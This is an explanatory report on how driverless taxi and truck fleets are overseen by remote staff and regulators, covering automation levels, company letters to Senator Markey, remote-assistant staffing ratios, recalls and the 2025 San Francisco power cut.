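# Human Oversight and Incident Reporting in Driverless Vehicle Fleets

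## Remote staff, regulators and the terms they use

A driverless vehicle is a car or truck in which a computer system does all the driving and nobody sits ready to take the wheel. In the United States, Waymo (a sister company of Google), Tesla and Amazon's Zoox carry passengers in driverless taxis, or robotaxis, and Aurora hauls freight in driverless trucks. Staff in remote centres answer questions when a vehicle meets something it cannot handle, and deal with police officers and fire crews after a crash. The companies must report certain crashes and failures to public agencies, and much of what outsiders know about these fleets comes from those reports.

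### Levels of automation

Most of the terms come from J3016, a technical standard published by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. Regulators have copied many of them into law. The standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sorts vehicles into six levels, from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation). The US Department of Transportation and the United Nations both use the scale, according to *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' group. Levels 2 and 4 matter most for robotaxis.

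At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, but the person in the driver's seat is still the driver and has to watch the road and correct mistakes immediately. The version of Full Self-Driving that Tesla sells to private owners works this way. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person in the seat must respond when it signals them to take over. At Level 4, the system drives and also handles its own failures, so no human has to take over. It does this only within set limits of place, road type, speed and weather, which engineers call the operational design domain. Waymo classes its own system as Level 4. SAE reserves the name "automated driving system", or ADS, for Levels 3 to 5.

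A system's level describes what its designers built it to do, regardless of who is in the car. To a passer-by, a Level 4 prototype with a watchful employee at the wheel looks like a Level 2 car. The difference matters legally because California's permit rules for autonomous vehicles apply to Levels 3 to 5 but not Level 2, so a company could stay outside the permit system by calling its product driver assistance. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can check such labels. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), which explains the rules that California adopted in April 2026, lists the evidence the department may use, including company demonstrations, other regulators' reports and press coverage.

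### The driving task and the safe stop

An ADS performs all of what the standard calls the dynamic driving task. In *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of the new rules, the DMV defines this task to include steering, braking and accelerating, watching the road, responding to objects, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task excludes "strategic" functions such as choosing the destination and the waypoints along the route.

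Under that exclusion, a remote worker who sends a taxi down a different street changes its trip but does not drive it. The distinction is less clear when the same person suggests a particular path around an obstacle, because planning a manoeuvre is part of the driving task.

Engineers use "fallback" for the response when the ADS fails or the vehicle reaches the edge of the conditions it can handle. In a Level 4 vehicle, the ADS performs the fallback itself and tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which the DMV defines as a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The definition does not specify where the vehicle should stop, so a car can satisfy it by halting in a live traffic lane or by pulling over to the kerb, though the dangers are different. Pulling over is not always safer. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car belonging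 to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then moved towards the kerb with the pedestrian underneath.

### Four human roles

Suppose a taxi with a Level 4 ADS turns into a narrow street where a delivery van blocks its lane. To get past, the taxi must cross the centre line into the oncoming lane. How a human helps depends on the job the company has given them.

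During early testing, a test driver sits in the driver's seat and watches the street, the car's movements and the behaviour of the ADS. If the ADS steers around a van and pulls out in front of a cyclist, for example, the test driver has to brake immediately. The DMV's rules require all of this, so the test driver is responsible for a safe outcome even with both hands off the wheel.

A remote assistant sits in an office that may be hundreds of miles away. The taxi stops behind the van and sends a question. The assistant looks at the camera images and might reply that the van is parked and suggest going round it in the oncoming lane. The ADS then works out when to pull out and how fast to go, and it still has to brake for the cyclist. In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo places its own remote staff in this role, describing them as giving advice that the ADS can use or reject.

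A remote driver personally steers the taxi around the van, using live video and a set of controls. For those few seconds the human is effectively the driver, and the DMV requires them to have a licence for that type of vehicle. Unlike a test driver, a remote driver has to deal with a delay, because the video takes time to arrive and each command takes time to reach the taxi.

Continuous monitoring is a different job from all of these. A monitor watches one or more vehicles the whole time and might see the cyclist before the ADS reacts. What the monitor could then do depends on the controls the company provides. The DMV's draft lists remote assistance, remote driving, customer support and dispatching as kinds of remote support, but does not list monitoring separately. Waymo says its assistants do not monitor vehicles continuously. Most people who hear that humans oversee a robotaxi probably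 picture a monitor, but a fleet that has only remote assistants does not have one.

| Role | Who steers and brakes | Who watches the road | Who must act if the ADS fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test driver | The ADS, until the test driver takes over | The ADS and the test driver | The test driver, at once |
| Remote assistant | The ADS | The ADS | The ADS, by reaching a minimal risk condition |
| Remote driver | The remote driver | The remote driver, through cameras | The remote driver, while the connection holds |
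| Continuous monitor | The ADS | The ADS and the monitor | The ADS, unless the monitor also has controls |

The formal distinction between remote assistance and remote driving dates from 2021, when SAE added both terms in a revision, according to the trade magazine Assembly. The DMV first proposed its own wording for the two roles, then switched to SAE's after autonomous vehicle companies objected that the draft did not match industry standards.

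Performing the driving task is also separate from being legally responsible for it. Under California's new rules, a police officer who sees a driverless car commit a moving violation can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company, regardless of what a remote assistant may have advised.

### What each agency can do

Each state decides who may operate driverless vehicles on its roads, and no single body licenses them for the whole country. Federal agencies deal with defects and accidents.

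The California DMV issues permits in stages. A company first tests with a test driver, then without one, and only then applies to deploy, which includes carrying passengers or goods for a fee. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), each step requires 50,000 test miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. The company must also present a "safety case", a structured argument, with evidence, that its vehicles and operations are safe. The DMV can suspend or revoke a permit, or impose narrower limits on fleet size, location, speed or weather. In November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after several had driven into construction zones. A DMV spokesman quoted in Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) called the freeway operations "an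 imminent hazard to public safety".

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates the taxi service rather than the vehicle. A robotaxi company needs the DMV's permission to put its cars on the road and the CPUC's permission to carry the public in them and charge fares. A company that only hauls freight does not need the CPUC's passenger permit.

A 2025 Texas law requires authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles, which the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict or revoke, according to its *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Nevada limits fleet sizes, and in August 2026 its regulators allowed Tesla up to 5,000 vehicles in the first year, and Waymo and Aviari up to 1,000 each, according to the Nevada Department of Business and Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026).

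The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety at the federal level. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles without NHTSA approving new models in advance, and the agency intervenes when it suspects a defect. Its Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, and one report can be enough to start an investigation. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records that the agency opened an inquiry into an estimated 3,067 Waymo vehicles on 28 January 2026, after a single report that one had struck a child near a school.

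If NHTSA finds a safety defect it can order a recall, though companies usually file one themselves first. Robotaxis seldom have to go to a garage for a recall, because the company changes the software or switches off the faulty function until it has a remedy. In June 2026 NHTSA acknowledged a Waymo recall of 3,871 driving systems because the software could drive a car into a closed freeway construction zone (NHTSA, 2026). In November Waymo filed two more recalls on one day. One concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, a defect Waymo had already corrected. The other came after cars entered closed freeway lanes eleven times between 1 October and 9 November. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reported that Waymo had no final fix for that defect, so it kept its cars off freeways.

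The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot compel a company or another agency to adopt them. The two federal agencies have played different roles in investigating Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. NHTSA opened a defect investigation in October 2025, and Waymo filed a recall that December. The NTSB announced in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) that it would look for the cause and intended to issue safety recommendations.

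### How large the fleets are

Waymo has the largest American fleet. Each of its two November recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, which Rivers took to be every driverless vehicle the company runs. Waymo had put its fleet at 3,000 in February, so the fleet grew by about half in nine months. Recalls give a fairly good count of these cars because Waymo owns them all. For its June recall, Waymo determined the number from its own records of which vehicles could run without a driver, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

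Tesla's fleet is harder to count. Texas's public register listed only 42 Tesla vehicles when it opened in late May 2026 (Quartz, 2026). By late November it listed 1,107 Cybercabs, Tesla's two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, including 285 added on a single day. Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, noted that Texas lets the company keep its own list and that riders had logged just 518 of the cars. The register shows how many Cybercabs Tesla is allowed to use, which could be far more than the number that carry passengers on a given day.

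As a rough check, Waymo was driving about seven times as many robotaxi miles a week as Tesla nationwide in late October, according to Lambert (2026) in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*. In early December, Tesla announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles, against more than 200 million for Waymo. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether Tesla's total included miles under human supervision, so the two totals may not measure the same thing.

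The other fleets are much smaller. In May the Texas register listed 317 vehicles from Avride, 47 from Nuro and 35 from Zoox, compared with 577 from Waymo. Aurora had the most trucks, with 91, according to The Alert Desk's *Waymo Leads Texas in Autonomous Vehicle Registrations*, a news aggregator's summary. These figures cover one state and are half a year old, so they give only a sense of scale.

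Nearly all of these numbers come from the companies. Waymo counted the vehicles in its own recall, Tesla keeps its own list in Texas, and the inquiry into the child's injury began with a crash report that Waymo was required to file. Regulators can question the figures, but they seldom have independent ones to compare them with. That leaves open how much human oversight driverless fleets have and whether the companies report their failures honestly.

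## What companies say about their remote staff

The most detailed public account of remote staff is a set of letters that seven companies wrote to Senator Edward J. Markey in early 2026. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had sent 14 questions each to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on 3 February (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). He asked what remote assistants may do, where they work, how often they step in, how long messages take to reach them and whether their advice had ever contributed to a crash. May Mobility runs driverless vehicles for transit authorities and ride-hailing companies. Motional develops robotaxis, which usually still carry a human supervisor.

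Aurora and Waymo replied on 17 February, four others on 3 March and Tesla on 26 March. Markey's staff sent follow-up questions and published their conclusions on 31 March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Lawyers and policy staff signed six of the seven letters, and Waymo's head of operations signed the other. The letters are better evidence of what each company tells its remote staff to do than of how well the staff do it.

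The companies largely agree on the basic job of remote staff. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's remote specialists can give a truck only information and advice, and that the truck acts on it "only if and when it can find a way to do so safely". Five of the other companies described much the same arrangement. Tesla also lets its staff drive a car remotely in some circumstances.

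### A Waymo request from start to finish

The ADS sends a request when it encounters something ambiguous. According to Waymo's letter, it may also send one as an extra check when it could confidently proceed without help. Each request goes to an available assistant whom Waymo has certified for that type of question. Some questions are simple, such as whether the cabin is empty or clean. Harder ones involve suggesting a path around an obstacle.

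The ADS keeps driving while it waits for an answer, and Waymo wrote that it resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before anyone responds. When an assistant does reply, the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", including transmission and the time the assistant needs to look at the scene. The assistant then returns to a shared pool and takes the next request, probably from a different car.

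The ADS compares the advice with current data from its sensors. In one of Waymo's examples, an assistant suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter the proposed path. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make room, then rejoined the road when the assistant proposed it. Waymo says it tests this ability to refuse unsafe suggestions in every software release. The other companies gave similar assurances, but the check on bad advice evidently does not catch every mistake. Markey's office pointed to a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information.

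Waymo (2026) described to the CPUC a case in which its cars stopped and waited for answers from remote staff. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that they may cross, and they stay where they are until they get an answer. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level. Answers slowed, and some cars waited at junctions on streets that were already congested. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 pm.

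Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and the fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove away by itself after more than 96% of those stops, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo cautioned that the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion, and that an expert would have to review each stop to be certain whether the car needed help. It has since added an alert for surges in requests for help and a way to mark a blacked-out area so that cars send fewer requests.

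The evening helps clarify a disagreement about what remote assistance is for. Several companies told Markey that a car which loses contact with its assistants will find a safe place to stop, and they offered this as proof that safety does not depend on those assistants. Markey's office concluded that if a car has to stop when the link fails, it relies on people to operate. Both can be right, since Waymo's fleet needed prompt answers to keep moving through San Francisco, even if no car needed one to avoid a collision. But the companies' argument works only if a car can find a safe place to stop unaided, and a car waiting at a dark junction has not done that.

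### Crashes and stranded cars

Waymo gives its most difficult cases to an Event Response Team of senior assistants, who all work in the United States. They respond to collisions, talk to passengers and police, and arrange towing. They also collect the photographs, police reports and sensor logs that Waymo uses in its reports to NHTSA and the California DMV.

A collision alert should reach staff in about a tenth of a second, but Waymo designs its cars to pull over after detecting a collision whether or not anyone confirms it. That saves time in a minor crash, but in one like Cruise's, the outcome depends heavily on whether the software has correctly identified what the car hit.

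The team also has a tool for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained member can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph for a short distance, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo said in February that nobody had ever used the tool outside training. It still says it has never used remote driving. The tool comes close to remote driving because a person decides, within very tight limits, that the car should move and roughly where.

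Tesla goes further by letting remote staff drive its cars. Its letter lists commands they can try first, such as a short nudge forwards or backwards, a system reboot or a new destination. If those fail, an operator may take direct control "as the final escalation maneuver". The operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and cannot then drive it faster than 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla says that direct control must begin from a standstill. The company says it allows direct control so that an operator can move a car out of a bad position immediately, without waiting for a fire crew or a Tesla employee to reach it.

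Driving slowly limits the damage from remote operators' mistakes but does not prevent them. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) counted three crashes with a remote operator in control: into a metal fence at 8 mph, a construction barricade at 9 mph and a tree stump at 2 mph. Tesla does not disclose how often its operators drive remotely, so a crash rate cannot be calculated from these figures.

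### Seven companies compared

The table draws on the letters and on the follow-up answers Markey's staff reported. One-way delay is the time data takes to travel between the vehicle and the remote centre, excluding the time a person needs to think.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Where they work | Driving licence | Shifts | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Coppell, Texas; Pittsburgh | US | 12 hours, three or four days a week | Not given |
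| May Mobility | Advise, or approve the vehicle's own plan | Ann Arbor, Michigan | US | 7 hours 45 minutes | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Advise, or approve the vehicle's own plan | Las Vegas | US, except for a few staff with a physical disability | Not given | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Advise | United States, sites not named | US | Not given | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, send set commands, drive at up to 10 mph | Austin, Texas; Palo Alto, California | US, held for at least three years | About 7.5 hours of active work | Not given |
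| Waymo | Advise; US team also has the 2 mph tool | Arizona, Michigan, two cities in the Philippines | US or Philippine | About 9 hours | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | Advise | United States, sites not named | US | Not given | 333 ms at worst |

Working conditions and training vary a good deal between companies for nominally the same job. May Mobility gives its assistants a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. An Aurora specialist may work a twelve-hour night shift, with lunch and other breaks away from the desk. Motional trains its staff for about 60 days. Waymo certifies people separately for each type of request, retrains them every six months and withdraws certification immediately after a mistake.

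Waymo measures whether assistants answer correctly and how long they take. Motional also tracks the time needed to resolve a request. Timing people gives them a reason to hurry, and neither company published an error rate that would show whether this makes their answers less accurate.

Markey had asked for average and worst-case delays. Waymo gave medians, which don't show how slow the worst connections are, and at May Mobility the worst case is more than three times the usual delay. Markey's office cited research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it acknowledged that no research or federal standard had set a comparable limit for remote assistance. Tesla, the only one of the seven companies to tell Markey it allows remote driving, gave no delay figure.

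### The dispute over staff in the Philippines

At a Senate hearing the day after the letters went out, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, disclosed under questioning from Markey that the company uses assistants overseas (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Waymo reported in its letter that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any moment and that roughly half of its assistants work in the Philippines. None of the other six companies has remote staff abroad.

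Markey first objected to the distance. Waymo answered that network routing affects delay much more than distance does, citing its centres in Arizona and Michigan, which have the same delay despite being over 1,000 miles apart. Markey's staff replied that the overseas delay is still two-thirds longer by Waymo's figures.

The arithmetic supports Waymo's position, at least for typical connections. A car travelling at 25 mph covers about one metre in the extra 100 milliseconds, and more than 30 metres in the three seconds a person might take to study the scene and answer. The delay therefore depends mostly on the person's response time rather than their location.

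Markey argued that an assistant who influences a car on American roads should have passed an American driving test, because traffic rules differ between countries. Waymo requires its overseas staff to hold a licence that the Philippine authorities recognise, pass drug tests, have a clean driving record and speak English at an upper-intermediate level. It trains them in local American road rules and reserves the most complex work for the team in the United States. That training may be more useful for a particular type of request than a general driving test taken years ago. Waymo already scores its assistants on correctness, so it could help settle the matter by comparing error rates in the two countries, but it gave Markey no such comparison.

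Markey's February letter also raised the possibility that hostile actors could seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". Waymo says its assistants have less control than that. An intruder with an assistant's tools could still send bad advice to many cars, and the ADS would have to recognise and reject it. Waymo says it encrypts the connections, restricts each account to the tasks its user is certified to do, and can move work to another site if a centre fails. A centre in Arizona would need some of these protections too.

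### The industry guide and the audit of Waymo

Waymo offered one outside check, announcing that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its remote assistance programme and found that it followed the industry's best practice (Waymo, 2025). The value of that finding depends partly on what the best practice requires.

AVSC (2023) is a 25-page set of guidelines from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group within SAE's family of organisations. It defines remote assistance, sets out a general process for it and suggests what training should cover. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* describes one of the guidelines' examples. A car reaches roadworks with temporary lines leading onto the shoulder, where it normally may not drive. It sends its camera and sensor data to an assistant, who confirms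 that it may follow the lines, and the ADS drives around the work.

Under this guidance, too, the vehicle is responsible for detecting hazards, so a company could follow it without showing that its staff would notice one.

The industry also wrote its own standard. Aurora told Markey that it had led the effort to define remote assistance, and SAE Update (2024) reported that AVSC's members must agree unanimously before publishing a best practice. A single member can therefore block a demanding requirement, though there is no evidence that one did here. Markey complained that the document did not identify the safety risks that remote assistance could introduce.

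For the audit, TÜV SÜD reviewed Waymo's training and working practices and spent several days at a remote assistance site. Waymo's letter adds that the auditors considered cybersecurity and checked whether the work was remote assistance rather than remote driving. This check is useful because outsiders otherwise have only the company's description of what its tools can do. Waymo told Markey that it knew of no other company that had undergone such an audit.

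Waymo did not say who paid for TÜV SÜD's audit of its remote assistance programme. The audited company normally pays, and it usually agrees the scope with the auditor as well. Such an audit can still establish that procedures exist and that staff followed them while the auditors were there, and TÜV SÜD has its own reputation to protect. But Waymo reported only that the programme passed, not how many requests the auditors examined or what faults they found. An audit of policies and practices also cannot show how often assistants give wrong answers, or how reliably the cars reject them. Waymo claimed more than such an audit can prove when it wrote that the audit "verifies over a decade of engineering rigor and operational excellence".

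In August 2026, AVSC added a best practice on training, assessment and human factors for remote staff (AVSC, 2026). Waymo had announced its audit result nine months earlier, so the audit could not have tested the programme against the new guidance.

### What the companies would not disclose

Markey asked how often vehicles call for help, per mile or per trip, and in what share of those sessions a person's input changes the vehicle's plan. None of the seven companies answered either question or provided the internal policies he requested, which would include the number of vehicles each assistant may cover.

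He also asked about crashes and near misses in which remote staff played a part. Motional said it had none. Waymo and May Mobility called the information confidential, although both pointed to the crash data they give NHTSA. Tesla did not address the question in its reply. Two of the three crashes that Electrek counted had already happened by then, but the public learned of the remote operators' role only in May, after Tesla stopped withholding the descriptions in its federal crash reports.

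The companies gave several reasons for not disclosing how often their cars send requests to remote staff. Waymo said competitors could use the figures to judge its engineering progress and growth plans. This is plausible, since remote staff cost money and the request rate affects how quickly a company can expand without hiring more of them. May Mobility argued that its rate changes constantly and that companies have no standard way to count sessions, so a comparison could mislead. If one company counts every question its software sends and another counts only the answers, the first will look more dependent on people even when their cars perform equally well.

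Waymo also argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well the ADS drives, because the ADS resolves most questions itself. It said improvements had "materially reduced" requests per mile, but gave no figure. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on autonomous vehicle safety, told AutoVision News that frequent calls may be expensive, but the danger comes when a confused car fails to call. A company under pressure to report fewer requests might make its cars less likely to call for help.

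These are good reasons not to rank companies by their number of requests, but weaker reasons to publish no figures at all. In the second half of his question, Markey asked for the share of sessions in which a person changed the plan, which would address much of Waymo's objection by leaving out questions the car had resolved alone. A company could also publish its own rate over time, with its method of counting, and nobody would need to compare it with a rival's. Waymo already tracks requests by city, time of day and mileage. Motional did release one trend, in which unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% by 2026. This shows that the reasons for requests changed, but not whether the total number rose or fell.

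Two of Waymo's arguments are also hard to reconcile. It told Markey that the number of requests was "not material to understanding the performance of the ADS", but also that releasing the data would give competitors "deep insights" into its engineering progress. The arguments could both hold if the figures expose staffing costs but reveal little about safety, though the case for secrecy would then be mainly commercial. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo at first claimed that its stoppage data was confidential too. It later released the figures for that event voluntarily, but reserved the right to withhold similar data in future.

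In a letter asking NHTSA to investigate, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) called remote assistants "not inherently unsafe" and said they might be an important safeguard. Markey complained that companies promise to remove human error from driving while concealing how much they still depend on human judgement. Even if a person never touches the controls, a car that needs advice on every trip is less autonomous than one that needs it once a month, and passengers and regulators cannot tell the two apart. He said he was working on legislation that would include reporting requirements.

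Markey has the stronger argument on that narrower point. The companies object that people might misread the numbers, but a clear definition would remove much of that risk. Until the companies publish request rates, outsiders have to estimate the workload from public information, mainly the size of Waymo's fleet and the about 70 people it has on duty.

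## How many vehicles one remote assistant covers

On 17 February 2026, Waymo reported 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistants on duty at any moment, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. People also call other numbers "the ratio" of vehicles to staff, and these can be more than twenty times smaller for the same company.

### Three ways to count

The ratio of 43 vehicles per assistant counts only assistants on duty at a given moment, so it is the figure most relevant to how long a car might wait for an answer.

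The number of vehicles per assistant employed is based on everyone on the rota, including people who are off shift or on holiday. Waymo gave Markey no headcount, but its shifts allow an estimate. Filling 70 desks day and night takes 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo's letter to Markey gives examples of nine-hour shifts, such as 5 am to 2 pm. If each person worked five of these a week, or 45 hours, Waymo would need about 260 people. If each worked 40 hours, it would need about 290. Holidays, illness and training would add more. On those estimates, Waymo has at most 10 to 12 vehicles per assistant employed. Aurora's specialists alternate between three and four 12-hour shifts a week, according to Interiano. That averages 42 hours, so each desk needs four people, a similar ratio to Waymo's.

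The ratio of vehicles to all support staff also counts mechanics, cleaners, roadside crews and customer support. Waymo told Markey that its remote assistants were a small part of the staff behind its fleet, and that it was creating "thousands of jobs". If 3,000 people supported the 3,000 vehicles, the ratio would be one vehicle per person. That ratio is useful for judging whether a robotaxi business can make money, but it has little to do with how many cars share one remote assistant's attention.

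A company could therefore quote 43 vehicles per assistant to look efficient or 10 to look well staffed, without changing how many assistants it has on shift. Lawmakers who set a ratio have to specify which one they mean.

The ratio also depends on which vehicles are counted. Waymo's fleet drove just over four million miles a week, an average of about 8 miles per vehicle per hour, day and night. Taxis in service usually move faster than that, so many cars must have been parked, charging or under repair. If the moving cars averaged 16 mph, about half the fleet was on the road at a typical moment, and each assistant covered about 21 moving cars. That number would be higher on a busy evening and lower before dawn, unless Waymo adjusts its staffing to match.

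Not all 70 assistants are available for any one request. They include the Event Response Team, whose members may be busy with a crash, and Waymo sends each request only to someone certified for that type of question.

Waymo told Markey that its operator-to-vehicle ratios were confidential on the same day that it published the two numbers needed to calculate one. It also declined to give San Francisco's supervisors the ratio at a hearing on 2 March, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). Waymo may have been protecting more detailed figures, such as how many cars per assistant it plans for in each city and at each hour, which would be more informative than the single ratio of 43.

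The February figure is also out of date. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, noted that Waymo was serving 13 metropolitan areas by September and still had not disclosed its exact fleet sizes. Waymo's November 2026 recalls each covered 4,488 vehicles. If those were the whole fleet, Waymo would have needed about 105 assistants on duty to keep the February ratio. With 70, each would have covered 64 vehicles. Waymo told Markey that requests grow more slowly than mileage and that it would adjust its staffing accordingly. A rising ratio of vehicles to assistants could therefore reflect either better software or thinner staffing, and outsiders could not tell which from the ratio alone.

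### How often the cars might need help

Mileage gives a slightly better idea of the workload. At four million miles a week, the fleet drives about 23,800 miles an hour, or 340 for each assistant on duty. The workload also depends on how many requests arise in those 340 miles, which Waymo and the other companies refused to tell Markey.

Waymo says only that an interaction "typically lasts only seconds", so the handling time of 20 seconds used here is a guess. At that speed, an assistant who never paused could answer 180 requests an hour, or one for every 1.9 miles the fleet drove. If the assistant were busy for six minutes an hour, requests would come every 19 miles, and if busy for 36 seconds an hour, every 190 miles. The ratio is 43 vehicles per assistant in all three cases.

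By this calculation, assistants taking 20 seconds per request could have answered at most one request every 1.9 miles on average, and nobody could keep up that pace through a nine-hour shift. The cars could still have sent requests more often, because Waymo says its ADS resolves most of them before a person replies.

### Cruise's figures from 2023

The New York Times reported in November 2023, shortly after Cruise had stopped its driverless operations, that the company had 400 cars and 1.5 operations workers per vehicle. The workers intervened every 2.5 to five miles, according to two people familiar with the operations cited by the newspaper (quoted in DSHR's Blog, 2023). Many readers took this to mean that people were more or less driving the cars.

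Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied on the online forum Hacker News that remote staff were helping the cars 2–4% of the time on average in complicated city settings, and that reducing this further would save little money. A spokesperson then told CNBC that a remote assistance session typically occurred every four to five miles, and that a car often opened one as a precaution, Gizmodo reported. Cruise also told CNBC that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*.

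The newspaper's 1.5 people per car and the company's 15 to 20 cars per person are compatible, because the first counts all operations staff and the second counts only remote assistants on duty. At 15 to 20 cars each, a fleet of 400 would need 20 to 27 assistants on duty. With four or five people sharing each position across shifts, the company would need around 100 assistants in total. If the newspaper's ratio applied to all 400 cars, there were about 600 operations staff, so most of them did work other than remote assistance.

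Cruise's figures also show roughly how busy its assistants were. If all the cars are driving, an assistant covering 15 cars that each need help 2% of the time is occupied for 30% of a shift, and one covering 20 cars at 4% is occupied for 80%. These results suggest that Cruise was counting assistants on duty, although The Truth About Cars wrote that it "employs" one for every 15 to 20 vehicles. If Cruise had counted everyone on its payroll, each assistant on duty would have covered 60 cars or more, and those cars would have needed more than one person's full attention unless many were parked.

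At an average of 15 mph, a car covers four to five miles in 16 to 20 minutes. If it needs help for 2–4% of that time, each session lasts about 20 to 50 seconds, so the 20 seconds assumed for Waymo is at the short end of the range estimated from Cruise's numbers.

Waymo's published staffing could handle even Cruise's request rate. At one session every 4.5 miles, each Waymo assistant would get about 76 requests an hour. These would take 25 minutes at 20 seconds each. At 45 seconds each they would take 57 minutes, which is arithmetically possible but leaves almost no slack. Waymo's cars may well need help much less often than Cruise's did, as the company says, but having two to three times as many vehicles per assistant does not prove it.

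| Ratio | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles per assistant on duty | 15 to 20 | About 43 |
| Vehicles per assistant employed | About 3 to 5, estimated from shifts | About 10 to 12, estimated from shifts |
| Vehicles per member of all support staff | About 0.7 | Not known |

### Why requests that arrive together cause trouble

Assistants who have plenty of spare time on average can still fall behind when many cars need them at once. The 70 assistants in the earlier example, each taking 20 seconds per request, can together answer 3.5 requests a second. If the cars send three requests a second, hardly any cars have to wait.

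Now suppose demand rises to four requests a second. The assistants can handle only 3.5 a second, so the backlog grows by 1,800 an hour. A car that sends a request after 30 minutes has 900 others ahead of it and waits more than four minutes. After an hour, the wait is nearly nine minutes. If demand then drops back to three a second, the assistants need another hour to clear the backlog.

A real queue would be less orderly. Some cars would resolve their problems without help and drop out, and a car that is already waiting may not send a new request. But a stopped car can block the one behind it, which may then need help too. In a comment for Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that robotaxis had blocked one another during the San Francisco power cut. Staff may have to free blocked cars in a particular order, which is difficult if each request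 concerns only one car and goes to whichever assistant is available.

Sharing assistants across a whole fleet greatly shortens waits as long as the requests are unrelated. Under standard queueing formulas, which assume random arrivals and varied handling times, a car waits 80 seconds on average if one assistant works alone and is busy 80% of the time with requests that average 20 seconds. If 70 equally busy assistants share a single queue, the average wait is less than a tenth of a second, even with the same number of vehicles per assistant, because somebody is nearly always free. A large operator can therefore assign more vehicles per assistant than a small one and still answer faster on an ordinary day. This advantage disappears when thousands of cars meet the same problem at the same time.

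When remote assistants are too busy, companies can add staff or reduce demand. Zoox told Markey in a letter that it monitors how busy its assistants are and will call in more of them, move work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Reducing the number of cars helps most if done early, because it doesn't help a car already waiting at a junction.

### The San Francisco power cut

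During the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, Waymo's remote staff faced a backlog of requests from cars that had stopped at dark traffic signals to have a person confirm they could cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, reported that the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller, and said it had worked in smaller outages.

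The timing fits the queue example. Traffic signals began failing at about noon, but Waymo told the CPUC that its cars had no notable difficulty with them for the first few hours. The surge in requests did not come until about 5 pm.

Waymo's published staffing figures do not easily explain the backlog. If each of the 7,000 crossings had produced a request, all within a single hour, the cars would have sent about two requests a second, while 70 assistants taking 20 seconds each could have answered 3.5. Checking a dark junction may take much longer than 20 seconds, or few of the assistants may have been free and certified to do it. Waymo may also have had fewer people on duty than it did in February. There may have been more requests than crossings, because the 7,000 leaves out crossings that failed, and cars may have sent several requests from the same junction or others because of blocked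 streets. Waymo's filing contains no count of requests, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, but the spare capacity was evidently much smaller than this simple calculation suggests.

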